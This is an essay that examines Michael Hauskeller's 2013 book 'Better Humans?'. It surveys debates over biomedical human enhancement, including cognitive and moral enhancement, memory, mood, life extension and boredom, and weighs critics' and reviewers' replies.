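# Michael Hauskeller's "Better Humans? Understanding the Enhancement Project" (2013)

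## The central argument about what "better" means, and how reviewers judged it

*Better Humans? Understanding the Enhancement Project* (2013), by Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher then at the University of Exeter, is a book about human enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines this as the use of biomedical interventions to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Examples include cosmetic surgery and drugs that healthy people take to run faster or remember more. Schooling, exercise and eyeglasses also improve people, but the debate mostly leaves them aside. Hauskeller uses "the enhancement project" to mean the organised effort to make better human beings by biomedical means.

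Whether an intervention counts as enhancement depends on its use. An operation that strengthens the ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants an advantage over rivals. Some cases are harder to classify. Hirsch (2025), a medical ethicist in Munich, discusses two short boys who might both receive growth hormone. One has a hormonal disorder and the other inherited his height, so only the first would count as a patient, though other children may bully them both. Philosophers argued hard over this distinction in the 1990s. In a later paper, *A Cure for Humanity*, Hauskeller recalled that nearly everyone agreed therapy was good, so critics who could not distinguish enhancement from therapy would have lost their reason for rejecting enhancement.

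Around 2013, the two sides of the enhancement debate were known as transhumanists and bioconservatives, though the second label usually comes from opponents. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the most prominent of them, and in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* he described Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben as bioconservatives. Other leading advocates of enhancement were Julian Savulescu, Ingmar Persson and John Harris. In *Getting better all the time*, Harris called enhancement a moral duty and listed Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas among its opponents. Hauskeller belongs with the critics, though his grounds are secular.

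Acumen published the 212-page book on 30 April 2013, and a Routledge edition followed in 2014. It has eleven chapters: an introduction, nine chapters on intelligence, morality, mood, human nature, long life, the merging of people with machines, beauty, strength and "being at home in the world", and concluding remarks. The publisher's page includes endorsements from the bioethicists Bert Gordijn and Ruth Chadwick, but reviewers were more critical.

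### The missing standard

Hauskeller's *Introduction* begins with James Watson, the molecular biologist and Nobel laureate. In 1998, Watson answered critics of germ-line intervention (genetic change that a person's descendants inherit) by asking why we shouldn't make better human beings by adding genes, if we could. Framing the issue this way makes objections seem irrational, since it is hard to see how creating something better could be wrong. In *Cognitive Enhancement – To What End?* (2013), a paper close in wording to the book's opening, Hauskeller calls the position behind Watson's question meliorism. A meliorist takes for granted that making better humans is good, and so thinks that only technical and safety questions remain.

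Watson spoke only of knowing how to make better humans. Hauskeller begins his reply by pointing out that this assumes people already know what a better human would be, agree about it, and lack only the means. He also worries about whether anyone could justify the experiments scientists would need to do to learn the technique, but he concentrates on the word "better".

To rank things of one kind, a person needs a standard for that kind. Hauskeller's example is cars. If cars had a single purpose, such as carrying people over the ground as fast as possible, the faster of two cars would be the better one. But drivers also want safety, comfort, economy and elegance. If one driver prefers a Japanese car because it uses less fuel and another prefers a German car because it is safer, it would be futile for them to argue over which is better simply as a car. Agreement on what makes a good human being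 is even less likely, because humans, unlike cars, were not built for any purpose. Watson himself hoped that genetics would do away with "stupid children" and "ugly girls", which suggests a standard of brains and looks. Someone else would put moral goodness or happiness first.

On this view, people can only become better *at* something. Hauskeller writes on page 8 that a tennis player who wins most of her matches against strong opponents is a good tennis player, but that nobody will call her a good human on that account. (Janning, in his review *Better Humans?* (2014), quotes the sentence without its "not", evidently by mistake.) Hauskeller applies the same thought to Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders that healthy people also take. It counts as an enhancer because its users perform certain tasks better. Whether anyone should welcome that depends on whether the task is worth doing, and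 for whom.

The argument has a gap here, because having several standards does not always prevent a verdict. A car that is safer, faster, cheaper to run and more comfortable than another is better whatever the driver cares about, and some changes to human beings might be like that. A stronger immune system is an obvious candidate. The lack of a single standard is a problem only when a gain by one standard brings a loss by another.

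Hauskeller thinks this happens often. His example on page 9, reported in Anomaly's review *Better Humans?* (2013), is compassion. A drug or genetic change that raised someone's everyday compassion might also make them less cheerful, because they would notice more suffering and feel it more. Both traits are worth having, but it may not be possible to raise both at once. In the *Concluding remarks*, Hauskeller extends the point by citing the anthropologist Franz Boas, who asked whether we want physical excellence, mental ability, creative power or artistic genius in man. Hauskeller answers that we cannot have it all. Every step in the enhancement project goes in some direction and closes off others, so it involves a decision about values even when the people taking it do not notice.

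Jonny Anomaly, then at Duke University, accepts that enhancement involves trade-offs but denies that much follows from them. More motivation or a better memory may bring anxiety or painful recollections of failed relationships, he argues, and still leave a person better off overall. Some people would benefit from more drive, and others from being better able to relax and enjoy what they have already done. He concludes that people will have to weigh risks and rewards, as they do with other kinds of medicine, and choose the package of traits they most prefer, a view he considers fairly uncontroversial. He adds that thoughtful advocates of enhancement already ask the questions Hauskeller puts to them.

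This reply works against anyone who wants to rule enhancement out, but it helps Watson less, because weighing compassion against cheerfulness requires some view of what each is worth, and genetics cannot supply one. This is less of a problem for medicine, since almost everyone in the debate accepts healing as an aim, whatever they think of going further. Hauskeller's argument therefore defeats meliorism in the strict sense, the claim that only technical and safety questions remain, but not the position of an advocate who admits to making value judgements and is ready to defend each one.

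### What human beings are "meant to be"

Advocates of enhancement often deny that human nature sets any limit on what people may do to themselves. In *Becoming truly human*, the book's fifth chapter, Hauskeller starts from a difficulty that C. S. Lewis raised about this attitude in *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis takes nature to be whatever lies outside human control and so restricts choice. If people removed every such restriction, including those in their own make-up, they would have nothing left in themselves to guide a decision, and any choice would be arbitrary.

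Advocates of enhancement therefore need some guide to what counts as better, and Hauskeller argues that they bring human nature back as a goal after dismissing it as a limit. He writes on page 86 that they present enhancement as a way of turning us into "what we are meant to be". On page 88 he asks why, and in what sense, it would be better to read and appreciate Proust than to read Tom Clancy's thrillers. Janning takes him to think that any such preference rests on some idea of what it is to be human.

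The charge applies to Bostrom and Harris, whom Hirsch cites for the view that constantly seeking to improve oneself is an essential part of being human. Hauskeller had already criticized this kind of reasoning in a 2009 paper, *Prometheus unbound*. He also criticizes the bioconservatives, saying on page 63 that both sides let the natural play "a normative role". Janning explains that bioconservatives treat nature as a sacred gift, while transhumanists appeal to a natural human desire to become better.

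But Janning shows that an advocate can prefer Proust to Clancy without any theory of human destiny. He suggests that Proust probably disturbs more people's habits of thought, which is good because it makes room for new experiences. Appreciating Proust may therefore do readers good even though it isn't part of the definition of a human being. So the argument in Chapter 5 applies to advocates who talk about what we are meant to become, but not to those who talk only about how a person's life goes.

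### A better life instead of a better human

In *Genetic interventions and the ethics of enhancement of human beings*, Savulescu writes that to enhance people is to help them live "a longer and/or better life than normal". In 2011 he, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane developed this into a definition known as the welfarist account. They distinguish functional enhancement, which improves a capacity such as vision or intelligence, from human enhancement, which improves a human being's life. On this account, as Hirsch describes it, a state of someone's body or mind is enhancing if it raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances.

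Savulescu and his colleagues accept some odd results of their definition. Duller hearing can be an enhancement for someone who lives amid constant noise. Twenty extra IQ points are not an enhancement if they don't improve the person's life. Cosmetic surgery may enhance one patient and not the next. Most medical treatment counts as a kind of enhancement, because it makes lives go better. Hauskeller's point that what counts as better depends on context is therefore no objection to the welfarist account, which already takes context into account and doesn't require a measure of human beings as such.

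They do need a way to measure how good a life is, however, and Hirsch objects that they never say what well-being is. Philosophers have three main theories of it: well-being is pleasure, or getting what one wants, or having certain things that are good for anyone. The same intervention can count as an enhancement under one theory but not under another. If well-being depends on a person's own attitudes, nobody can say whether something is an enhancement for that person without consulting them. Hirsch also doubts that a good life is the same as well-being, since someone who sacrifices a great deal for others may live a good life that is not good for him.

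Russell Blackford raised the same difficulty in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He expected Savulescu and his colleagues to answer that some interventions are good on any plausible theory of a good life, so in practice a very wide range of cases will cause no dispute. This is the same argument as the one about the car that is better on every count. Blackford found the answer attractive but suspected that people would often disagree, especially once they judged by religious ideas of the good life.

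The lack of a universal standard for "better" matters more when people choose for others than when they choose for themselves. An adult considering a memory drug can rely on her own idea of a good life, but parents choosing a child's genes cannot ask the child. Germ-line change, the subject of Watson's question, always involves choosing for someone who cannot be consulted, so Hauskeller's demand for a standard remains largely justified there.

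In reproduction, even the phrase "a better life for this person" can fail to apply. In a review of Harris's book *Enhancing Evolution* for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the reviewer borrows the bioethicist Becki Bennett's argument that altering genes at the very start of life does not make a particular child better off but brings a different child into existence. That is plainly true of choosing one embryo over another, but much less clear for repairing a single gene in an embryo that would have developed anyway.

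Harris instead defines enhancements by their effect, not the intention behind them, and the effect must be good. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, quotes him: "If it wasn't good for you, it wouldn't be enhancement." This same idea makes Watson's question so hard to answer, but it settles very little, because people can still dispute whether a given drug or gene is an enhancement. Rubin (2008), reviewing *Enhancing Evolution*, notes that Harris also likens enhancement to education, so that if one is good the other must be. The comparison helps less than it seems to, since people who all favour education still disagree about what schools should teach.

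The Progress Educational Trust reviewer, who does not object to enhancement as such, finds a similar gap in Harris's argument. The ability to navigate by echoes, as bats do, would improve a child's life at least a little. If enhancement is a duty, parents must provide this ability, along with an endless list of other improvements. Harris could avoid this problem by saying which enhancements matter most, but the reviewer finds no ranking in his book. A ranking would need a standard, which is what Hauskeller asked for.

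Harris does offer something like one elsewhere. As Hauskeller reports it, Harris counts a condition as harmful if a person would have a strong rational preference not to be in it. The condition is compared with the available alternatives, not with what is normal for the species, so the definition avoids any appeal to human nature. But Hauskeller observes that, by this standard, everyone with ordinary abilities becomes disabled once technology can make people more able than they are now.

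The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Enhancement*, as revised in November 2025, challenges Hauskeller's starting point more directly. It says that enhancements attempt to improve particular capacities and traits, not whole persons. If so, nobody needs to know what a better human is. Hauskeller anticipated this objection. He argues in the *Introduction* that the term "human enhancement" suggests that improving an ability improves the human being, though he concedes that this may not seem compelling at first. Watson had already spoken of better human beings, and the subtitle of *Enhancing Evolution* promises an ethical case for "making better people". Still, an advocate can stop using such language and continue to support enhancement drugs.

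The entry also accepts Hauskeller's point that enhancement involves trade-offs. According to the entry, enhancement works piecemeal, so it is usually more a matter of optimising than of approaching an ideal. For example, faster reflexes might help a fighter pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot to make more errors.

### Beauty, sport and the reviewers' verdicts

Anomaly thinks most of the middle chapters survey existing positions without adding new ones. In the chapter on beauty, though, Hauskeller makes the bold claim that human beauty cannot be improved upon, because "our standards of beauty are so much tied to the human form". Miah (2013), in his review *Better Humans?* for *Times Higher Education*, responds with the example of a fashion in Japan for injecting saline into the forehead to raise a bagel-shaped lump. The example shows that tastes can move far from the usual face, but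 hardly that they have left the human form behind. It also doesn't apply to ordinary cosmetic surgery, whose patients mostly want to look like good-looking humans.

Sport ought to be the best case for enhancement, since everybody accepts the stopwatch as a standard of what is better. Hauskeller does not dispute that standard, but he denies that winning has any more point than a hamster's decision to become the fastest runner on the wheel (p. 157), and he thinks that enhancement turns the athlete into a mere means for technology. Janning found this needlessly polemical. He replied that practising a tennis serve builds concentration and discipline, which may help the player off the court, whereas on Hauskeller's account "Roger Federer is just a hamster with a racket!" There are also more generous views of sport. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the World Anti-Doping Agency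 has been influenced by the view that the purpose of sport is the virtuous perfection of natural talents. A person who holds that view can oppose doping and still think competition worthwhile.

Anomaly complained that the book's arguments are "almost entirely negative" and leave the reader with a vague sense that we should accept whatever nature has given us, however unfair. He still expected defenders of enhancement to welcome the book's questions. His description is fair, but whether it identifies a fault depends on what Hauskeller owed his readers. Hauskeller could hardly supply a single standard of "better" when he thinks none exists.

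Miah called the rejection of enhancement compelling and the writing lively, but found that an understanding of what better humans would look like "proves elusive", which is close to Hauskeller's own thesis. Miah's main objection was that enhancement has already begun. People have laser surgery that leaves them with better than perfect sight, drink coffee to stay alert and put fluoride in the water supply. These examples are a stronger objection to people who find enhancement itself alarming than to Hauskeller, who can agree that sharper sight is useful for many tasks without agreeing that it makes a better human.

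Miah also objected that Hauskeller discusses analytic philosophers and bioethicists but leaves out posthumanist authors such as Donna Haraway and Elaine Graham. Posthumanists, as Miah describes them, want humanity to reconsider its place in the ecosystem and to use technology for the good of other species too. Leaving them out somewhat weakens the argument, because the relentless pursuit of self-improvement then stands for every kind of enthusiasm about technology.

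Janning was the friendliest of the three. He called the book a needed contribution and praised Hauskeller for staying with the question of what "better humans" could mean instead of forcing the subject into moral categories. He also made the most damaging criticism, that Hauskeller is inconsistent. Hauskeller will not say why Proust is better than Clancy and compares athletes to hamsters, yet late in the book he insists that Mozart's music has intrinsic value. He adds to the problem in the *Concluding remarks* by saying that none of the many lives people might lead is in itself better than any other. A defender could answer that music may be good in itself even if human beings have no common measure, but this does not account for the sport chapter. Calling athletic victory pointless ranks one way of spending a life below others, which Hauskeller cannot do while holding that no life is more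 worth pursuing than the rest.

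## Whether being smarter, happier or longer-lived makes a life better

Advocates who stop talking about better humans can still argue that some changes improve almost any life. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) names three capacities he thinks worth extending far beyond their present limits. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in body and mind. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as appreciating music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to people and events with "appropriate affect", or fitting feelings.

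Bostrom claims only that some lives with these extended capacities would be very good. He calls a capacity valuable in the sense that people ordinarily call health or money valuable, meaning that it normally makes life better, though not in every case. A robber may kill someone for her money, and a novelist in perfect health may never have the illness that would have made his book a masterpiece.

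Savulescu makes a similar claim about memory and self-control, as does *From Chance to Choice* (Allen Buchanan and others, 2000). Both treat these as general-purpose means, useful whatever a person wants from life. Savulescu also lists patience, foresight, a sense of humour and optimism, and says that self-control helps a builder or a soldier as much as a philosopher. If this is right, people can agree that a better memory is desirable without first agreeing on what a good human being is. Hauskeller replies that increasing these abilities can do harm, and that complete control over one's own mind would destroy the things one hoped to control.

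### Intelligence and memory

In *Becoming smarter* (2013), the book's second chapter, Hauskeller defined cognitive enhancement as any intervention in the brain that improves "the human knowledge situation", by helping people acquire, process, store or apply knowledge, or by widening the range of what they can know. Such interventions may use drugs, devices or genetic changes, though he regarded genetic enhancement as still largely science fiction. Healthy people were already taking Ritalin and modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, to concentrate and stay awake.

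In 2013, Hauskeller found the effects of most such drugs and devices "rather underwhelming", since they hardly took anyone beyond the normal human range. Researchers had observed the drugs' effects mostly in laboratories, and some of the benefit might have come from users' confidence that the drug would work. But his argument doesn't depend on the drugs being weak, because a much stronger drug would make it more important to ask what its users would do with it.

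In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard quote Hauskeller's definition and object that it ties enhancement to knowledge. They imagine a detective, Lestrade, whose genetic enhancement helps him see how facts explain one another. Given three suspects and ten facts about a murder, he quickly works out that Mr X did it. A colleague who takes Lestrade's word for it also knows that Mr X is guilty, but only Lestrade understands why.

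This would be no problem for Hauskeller if understanding were a kind of knowledge, but Carter and Pritchard argue that it isn't. In their example, Ethan comes home to find his house burning and asks a fire officer for the cause. She correctly tells him it was faulty wiring. But everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is on the way to a fancy dress party and would have misled him. On a common view, Ethan doesn't know the cause, because he could so easily have formed a false belief. Yet he does seem to understand why the house burned. If Lestrade solved the murder in similarly lucky circumstances, his enhancement would have given him understanding without knowledge. Carter and Pritchard therefore propose that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive achievement, which is success that comes mainly from a person's own ability.

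The correction matters less than it seems to, because Hauskeller's definition already includes processing and applying knowledge, which is much of what Lestrade does better. The correction also leaves open which achievements are worth having. Another of their examples challenges him more. Moddy takes modafinil, stays alert a little longer and solves a mathematical problem she would otherwise have abandoned. She still does the mathematics herself, and she may now attempt more difficult problems. For someone who loves mathematics, this is a gain even if nobody else benefits.

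Hauskeller is more persuasive about people who want enhancement for the sake of others. In his paper on cognitive enhancement, he quotes a 2009 *Time* article that imagined smart drugs helping cancer researchers race towards a cure and giving Wall Street executives wiser judgement. He thinks the executives would be more likely to find better ways to get rich. A drug may also help one person compete without helping the community. If every candidate for a job takes it, there is still only one job, though the employer may get more work done.

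He also discusses a proposal by Anton Vedder and Laura Klaming, of Tilburg Law School, to improve the memory of eyewitnesses with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to affect the brain. They reason that courts depend on witnesses, that memory is unreliable and that everybody has an interest in convicting the guilty, so the enhancement serves the common good. Hauskeller answers that constant surveillance of everyone would also help the police, but people want privacy as well as protection from crime, so they need not welcome everything that protects them. The stimulation might also bring back traumatic memories, and the witness would suffer them. He concludes only that an appeal to the common good cannot settle whether improving a witness's memory is right or wrong.

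Even on the same task, a drug can help one person and hinder another. Bromocriptine, which acts on the brain's dopamine system, improves performance on tests of executive function (such as planning and self-control) in people with below-average working memory but impairs it in people with above-average working memory.

Memory is Hauskeller's best example of an ability that people can have too much of. He cites the Russian neurologist A. R. Luria's study of a man with an extraordinary memory, and argues that retaining every detail makes it harder to think abstractly and deal with other people. He makes a similar point about intelligence, citing a study in which children with higher IQs at age eight were more likely to have depressive symptoms from about thirteen. This evidence is weaker, because the correlation does not show that raising a child's IQ would make the child depressed.

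These examples count against the view that more memory is always better, but not against Bostrom, who says only that better memory normally helps, or Savulescu, who describes the improvement as being able to "remember important things when you want to". Luria's patient did not have an enhanced memory by that description, because he could not keep unimportant things out.

Forgetting can also be an improvement. A drug that dulls the memory of an assault could relieve a victim who is haunted by it. According to Hauskeller, she may also lose an accurate picture of herself and of what has happened to her, so the drug is an enhancement only if we look at the suffering it removes and ignore everything else. This is too strict, because she could consider both effects and still choose relief. The loss also depends on the drug. If it erases the memory, she no longer knows something important about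 her own life, but if it only weakens the terror, she still knows what happened and may judge her present safety more accurately than before.

### Control over memory and mood

Savulescu's phrase "when you want to" introduces a different ideal, control. Hauskeller observes that advocates of enhancement usually turn to it when they admit that more memory or more feeling can be a burden. They say that a person is better off being able to decide what to remember and feel, but Hauskeller thinks this is self-defeating.

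Hauskeller argues that people know who they are through their memories, which connect them to the lives they have lived. If people could choose what to remember, that connection would break, and they, or perhaps other people, would choose their identity. He regards a memory that someone has selected or composed as a fiction. He illustrates the loss with two films. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, two lovers have their memories of each other erased and destroy part of themselves. In *Memento*, a man who can't form new memories seems unable to love, hate or befriend anyone.

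Hauskeller makes a parallel argument about emotion. To have an emotion is to be moved by something beyond our control, which is why emotions connect us to the world. Someone who could be happy or sad at will could no longer learn anything about her situation from her feelings. He suggests that happiness may require some lack of control, in which case giving people more control could not make them happier.

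In *Feeling better*, the book's fourth chapter, Hauskeller (2013) grants that feeling better is a worthwhile goal and perhaps the only one, but he also presents the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's argument that happiness must remain the exception. Schopenhauer held that happiness is the experience of a fulfilled desire and that a desire is the painful awareness of lacking something, so every happy moment needs an unhappy one before it. This is doubtful as a general account, since a person can enjoy an unexpected piece of music without having wanted it. But it does suggest why a drug that simply kept people pleased might change how they relate to what they want. The chapter also discusses the idea that happiness and authenticity go together, so that an unhappy life is "ipso facto inauthentic" (p. 69). Janning calls this one of the debate's more desperate claims and points out that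 if being authentic means being in an honest state of mind, people who were always happy would mostly be inauthentic.

Hauskeller's argument is about full control, which few people want. Someone who can remember a colleague's name on demand controls when the memory comes but not what it contains, so the memory is as true as before. His objection does hold against rewriting the memory of a quarrel so that the other person started it. The book itself, as Anomaly reports it from pages 10 to 12, makes the more cautious claim that better memory or impulse control may make people less happy if it also makes them less capable of being moved.

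A similar distinction applies to emotion. Someone who walks round the block before answering an insulting letter is controlling her anger, but she still feels it. Bostrom's "appropriate affect" requires only this kind of control, since his emotionally enhanced person can still be upset or angry where that is justified. A drug that helped an irritable man feel glad at good news would bring his feelings closer to the facts, while one that let him switch off his grief at a friend's funeral would take them further away. Advocates can defend the first drug without defending the second, but they then need to explain which feelings are appropriate.

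C. S. Lewis's argument in *Becoming truly human* also doesn't apply to partial control. He argues that people who had removed every natural limit would have nothing left to guide their choices, but this applies only if everything is up for choice at once. A shy woman who wants to be bolder may want it because she loves company, and that love guides her decision while her shyness changes. She might later change something else, guided by what she values then. After many such changes, little of her original character might remain, but she would always have had something to guide her choices.

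Hauskeller also takes from Lewis the point that any power "we" gain over nature is a power that some people can use over others. This worry applies even if nobody has complete control of anything. If an army pilot can steer an aircraft by thought through a brain-computer link, other people may be able to use the same link to influence the pilot's mind. That would depend on the device's design, since one that only reads signals from the brain is less dangerous than one that also sends signals to it.

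### The body and the machine

The seventh chapter, *Going cyber* (2013), traces the wish for control from the outside world to the body. Most animals alter their surroundings to suit themselves, and humans do so more thoroughly than any other. But a hostile environment can kill people only because their bodies can die, so to be really safe, it seems, they must also gain complete control over the body. Hauskeller opens with a character in D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* who wants to be rid of bodies altogether.

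This explains why some transhumanists want to merge with machines, but safety is not the same as control. A pacemaker makes its owner safer by keeping her heartbeat steady, but it gives her no more control over her body, and she now depends on the people who make and maintain it. Miah reports that Hauskeller expects brain implants to leave people without authenticity or a sense of self. That claim seems too sweeping, since it is more plausible for an implant that controls its user's moods than for one that restores movement or hearing.

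The most extreme proposal for escaping the body's frailty is to copy the mind into a computer. García-Barranquero (2021), in *Transhumanist Immortality*, describes a version in which technicians freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer and run a simulation of what they find. He objects that nobody knows whether the simulation would be conscious or whether it would be the same person. If it were not the same person, he notes, following the philosopher Nicholas Agar, uploading would only be a new way to commit suicide. García-Barranquero also sees an advantage in keeping a biological body, because someone who has one can still die when she no longer wants to live.

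### Whether death is an evil and whether a longer life is better

In the sixth chapter, *Living longer* (2013), Hauskeller sets out the case for extending life before he attacks it. Almost everyone appreciates being alive and does not want to die, unless something terrible has happened to them. On this view, life is therefore a good and death an evil, so an indefinitely long life must be an improvement.

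Hauskeller calls the last step the immortalist fallacy. He writes on pages 89 and 90 that most people will say they don't want to die, but that many of them may also say they don't want to live forever. These answers are consistent, even though the only way to avoid living forever is to die. A guest at a party may never want to leave just then, and still not want the party to go on forever.

García-Barranquero accepts the conclusion but thinks Hauskeller should make the premise clearer. Bostrom and Hauskeller say that people "normally" do not want to die. He would say instead that people do not want to die under their present circumstances. They cannot know what they will want under very different ones. Aubrey de Grey, a leading campaigner against ageing, similarly told him that it makes no sense to have an opinion now about living to 1,000, because whether people want to die depends on how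 good their lives are at the time. This weakens both Bostrom's appeal to people's wish to stay alive and Hauskeller's appeal to the fact that some people say they don't want to live forever.

Surveys don't strongly support either side. Bostrom cites one in which only 27 per cent of respondents, given how they expected old age to be, wanted to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the survey, 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth it even if they had to exercise, watch their diet and avoid alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people who name a lower age are picturing years of poor health. He predicts that most would choose the longer life if they actually had a pill that kept them young.

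Whether death is an evil is a separate question. According to Anomaly, Hauskeller follows the Greek philosopher Epicurus in arguing that if the dead experience nothing, being dead can be neither good nor bad for them. The usual reply is that death is bad because it deprives people of good things they would otherwise have had. *Life Extension and the Badness of Death* begins its case for longer life from this view. Hauskeller says on page 99 that even if death were an evil, living forever need not be a good. That is correct, but by the same reasoning, more years may be good for the living even if death is not bad for the dead. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, write that recent research shows ageing is malleable, so it may be possible to delay chronic disease, which a person can want without holding any view about death.

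In a later article, *Killing Death/Sharing Life* (2016), Hauskeller tries to make death matter less without relying on Epicurus. He suggests that people dread death because they think of themselves as cut off from all other life. When he looks at his eight-year-old son, or at an old couple walking hand in hand, he feels that his own life extends into theirs. He adds that modern medicine often gives patients three more months in a hospital, away from everyone they care about. This is a good argument against prolonging life no matter what. It is a weaker argument against adding healthy years, because people could spend them with the children and friends whose lives they share.

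One of the book's arguments against extending life uses Immanuel Kant's test that a person should act only on principles that everyone could follow. On page 96 Hauskeller considers the principle "if we can abolish death, we will do so". He argues that not everyone could act on it, because resources are limited and the population is growing, so a Kantian should reject life extension. Anomaly objects that this principle leaves out the action's purpose and the conditions in which a person would perform it. He proposes instead "I will use biomedical technology to extend my life, provided resources are sufficiently abundant." Everyone could follow this principle, and it would forbid life extension in severe scarcity.

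Anomaly's condition is about the shortage that caused the problem and applies to everybody, so it is not a special exemption for one person. This answers the objection that any selfish principle could pass with enough conditions. Hauskeller's argument is then reduced to a practical question about how many long-lived people the world could support.

### The ageing mind and boredom

Hauskeller had already argued in a 2011 paper, "Forever Young? Life Extension and the Ageing Mind", that the advocates' goal cannot be achieved. John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *Can the mind stay young forever?* (2013), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. People want to stay young, not just to go on living, and being young involves the mind as well as the body. Medicine may one day stop the body from ageing, but a mind grows older just by gathering experience, so nobody can stay young indefinitely.

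Danaher describes a study from 2000 by Margareta Nilsson and her colleagues, suggesting that feeling old depends less on the number of years lived than on being a burden on others, losing touch with one's former self and being separated from people who matter. Good health and long-lived friends might prevent all three. Hauskeller answers that findings about people who live 80 or 100 years may not hold for those who live 160. But the same uncertainty affects his own suggestion that there is a "threshold of loss" beyond which life becomes unbearable, because nobody has lived long enough to test it.

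Erasing old memories might keep the mind young, but it would have the drawback Hauskeller describes in his argument about control. If the erasure went far enough, the person who wanted a longer life would no longer be there to enjoy it. If it spared some basic sense of self, the person's life might resemble that of the patient H.M., who lived for more than fifty years without being able to form new memories.

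Danaher accepts that the mind must age, but doubts that this is bad, because older people may be wiser and more competent. Hauskeller agrees that never growing up would be a greater loss than growing up, but he thinks people who live longer have more moments behind them that they can never repeat. Danaher calls this nostalgia and expects it to be milder in people who have kept their abilities. They could still fall in love with someone new, though not for the first time.

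The book's more important worry is boredom. Hauskeller writes on page 105 that "we cannot endlessly continue looking upon the world with fresh eyes". The argument goes back to the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that people live for certain projects and would finish them if they lived long enough. They would then become bored, or change so often that they lost their sense of who they were. An obvious answer is that a long life would let people try what they had to give up, so that a philosopher could become a pianist after a century. In the 2011 paper, Hauskeller objected that if music really mattered to him he could not wait a hundred years for it, and that if philosophy mattered he would not stop. Danaher replies that some projects come to a natural end, and people can move on from them without regret. If other projects are rewarding forever, boredom is not inevitable.

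Anomaly considers boredom a deep problem and leaves open whether people could alter themselves to go on taking delight in things. He adds that many would like the chance to try, and that Hauskeller concedes that suicide is always an option. Bostrom likewise notes in a footnote that someone with the capacity for a very long life could stop using it at any time. Hauskeller admitted in 2011 that he would rather not have to make that decision, though he recognised that others might disagree. Danaher mentions a possible solution, credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that people who dislike the choice could let a machine pick the date of their death at random.

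Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, gives a better defence of Williams. He no longer contests the objection that people may never run out of things to live for. He argues that the possibility that they might is enough to support Williams, because a person who becomes indifferent to herself and the world before she dies has died too late. Being able to stop does not fully answer this, since she can discover her indifference only by living through some of it, and by then she may not care enough to act. But refusing treatment is also a risk. Someone who refuses it at 80 because she might be bored at 800 may give up centuries she would have enjoyed, and she will have no chance to change her mind.

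## Moral enhancement and the freedom to do wrong

Making people cleverer or longer-lived does not necessarily make them kinder. In *Making better humans better* (2013), the book's third chapter, Hauskeller returns to his doubts about giving smart drugs to Wall Street executives and cancer researchers, and adds that the researchers may decide that other things are more worth doing than looking for a cure. Some philosophers accept this limitation and conclude that we should also pursue moral enhancement, which is biomedical intervention intended to make people's motives or conduct morally better.

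### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The best-known case for moral enhancement dates from 2008. Harris attacked it, and Persson and Savulescu (2011) restated and defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everybody to know everybody else, and their tools affected only what was nearby. Persson and Savulescu think human moral feelings evolved to suit those conditions, so that people care about their own group and much less about strangers or later generations. Technology, however, now affects the whole planet.

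Persson and Savulescu then argue that it is easier to harm than to help. Any driver could plough into a crowd today and kill several people, but few drivers ever get the chance to save as many, because other people's lives must first be in danger. A life is like a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd", citing vaccines, which can save as many people as an epidemic would kill. They reply that the World Health Organization took ten years, working in every country, to eradicate smallpox, whereas people who released the virus in the major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. Their argument is stronger than Harris's, at least on killing and saving lives.

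In the twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy life on Earth. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain similar power this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They use the term Ultimate Harm for an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Even if very few people want to cause mass destruction, a huge population is bound to include some of them. Cognitive enhancement adds to the danger in one respect, because it speeds up the science that produces the weapons.

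Persson and Savulescu don't want to stop that science, since moral enhancement depends on it too. They want researchers to look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to be alike in their sense of justice. They regard moral education as too slow, because people have improved so little since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. Someone may know what is right and still not want it enough to overcome selfishness or hostility to outsiders. They admit that biomedical methods may also arrive too late.

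The argument is weakest on how many people the treatment would have to reach. Suppose one person in a million would destroy the world if given the means, and moral enhancement cut this to one in ten million. Out of eight billion people, 800 would still be willing to do it. Persson and Savulescu claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. But the people who most need the treatment are the least likely to volunteer, so a programme that made much difference would probably have to be compulsory.

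In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow points out that if people cannot use their existing technologies responsibly, there is little reason to trust them with a drug that changes motives. An authoritarian government could use it to make its citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good. A society with institutions strong enough to prevent this might be able to deal with war and climate change without the drug.

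### When generosity misfires

Hauskeller doubts that such treatments would have the effects their advocates want. According to Anomaly, who cites pages 45 and 46, Hauskeller argues that a chemical that increases people's sense of fairness may also change their behaviour in other ways, and may do harm unless everybody receives it. If only some people become more generous, stingy people can exploit them until cooperation breaks down. For example, if half the households in a village give more towards the upkeep of a shared well, the other half can give less and still have water.

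Persson and Savulescu have a partial answer, because they want to strengthen the sense of justice along with altruism. A just person gets angry at cheats and stops helping them. However, experiments suggest that a drug can increase generosity without making people less tolerant of unfairness, or can make them more tolerant of it.

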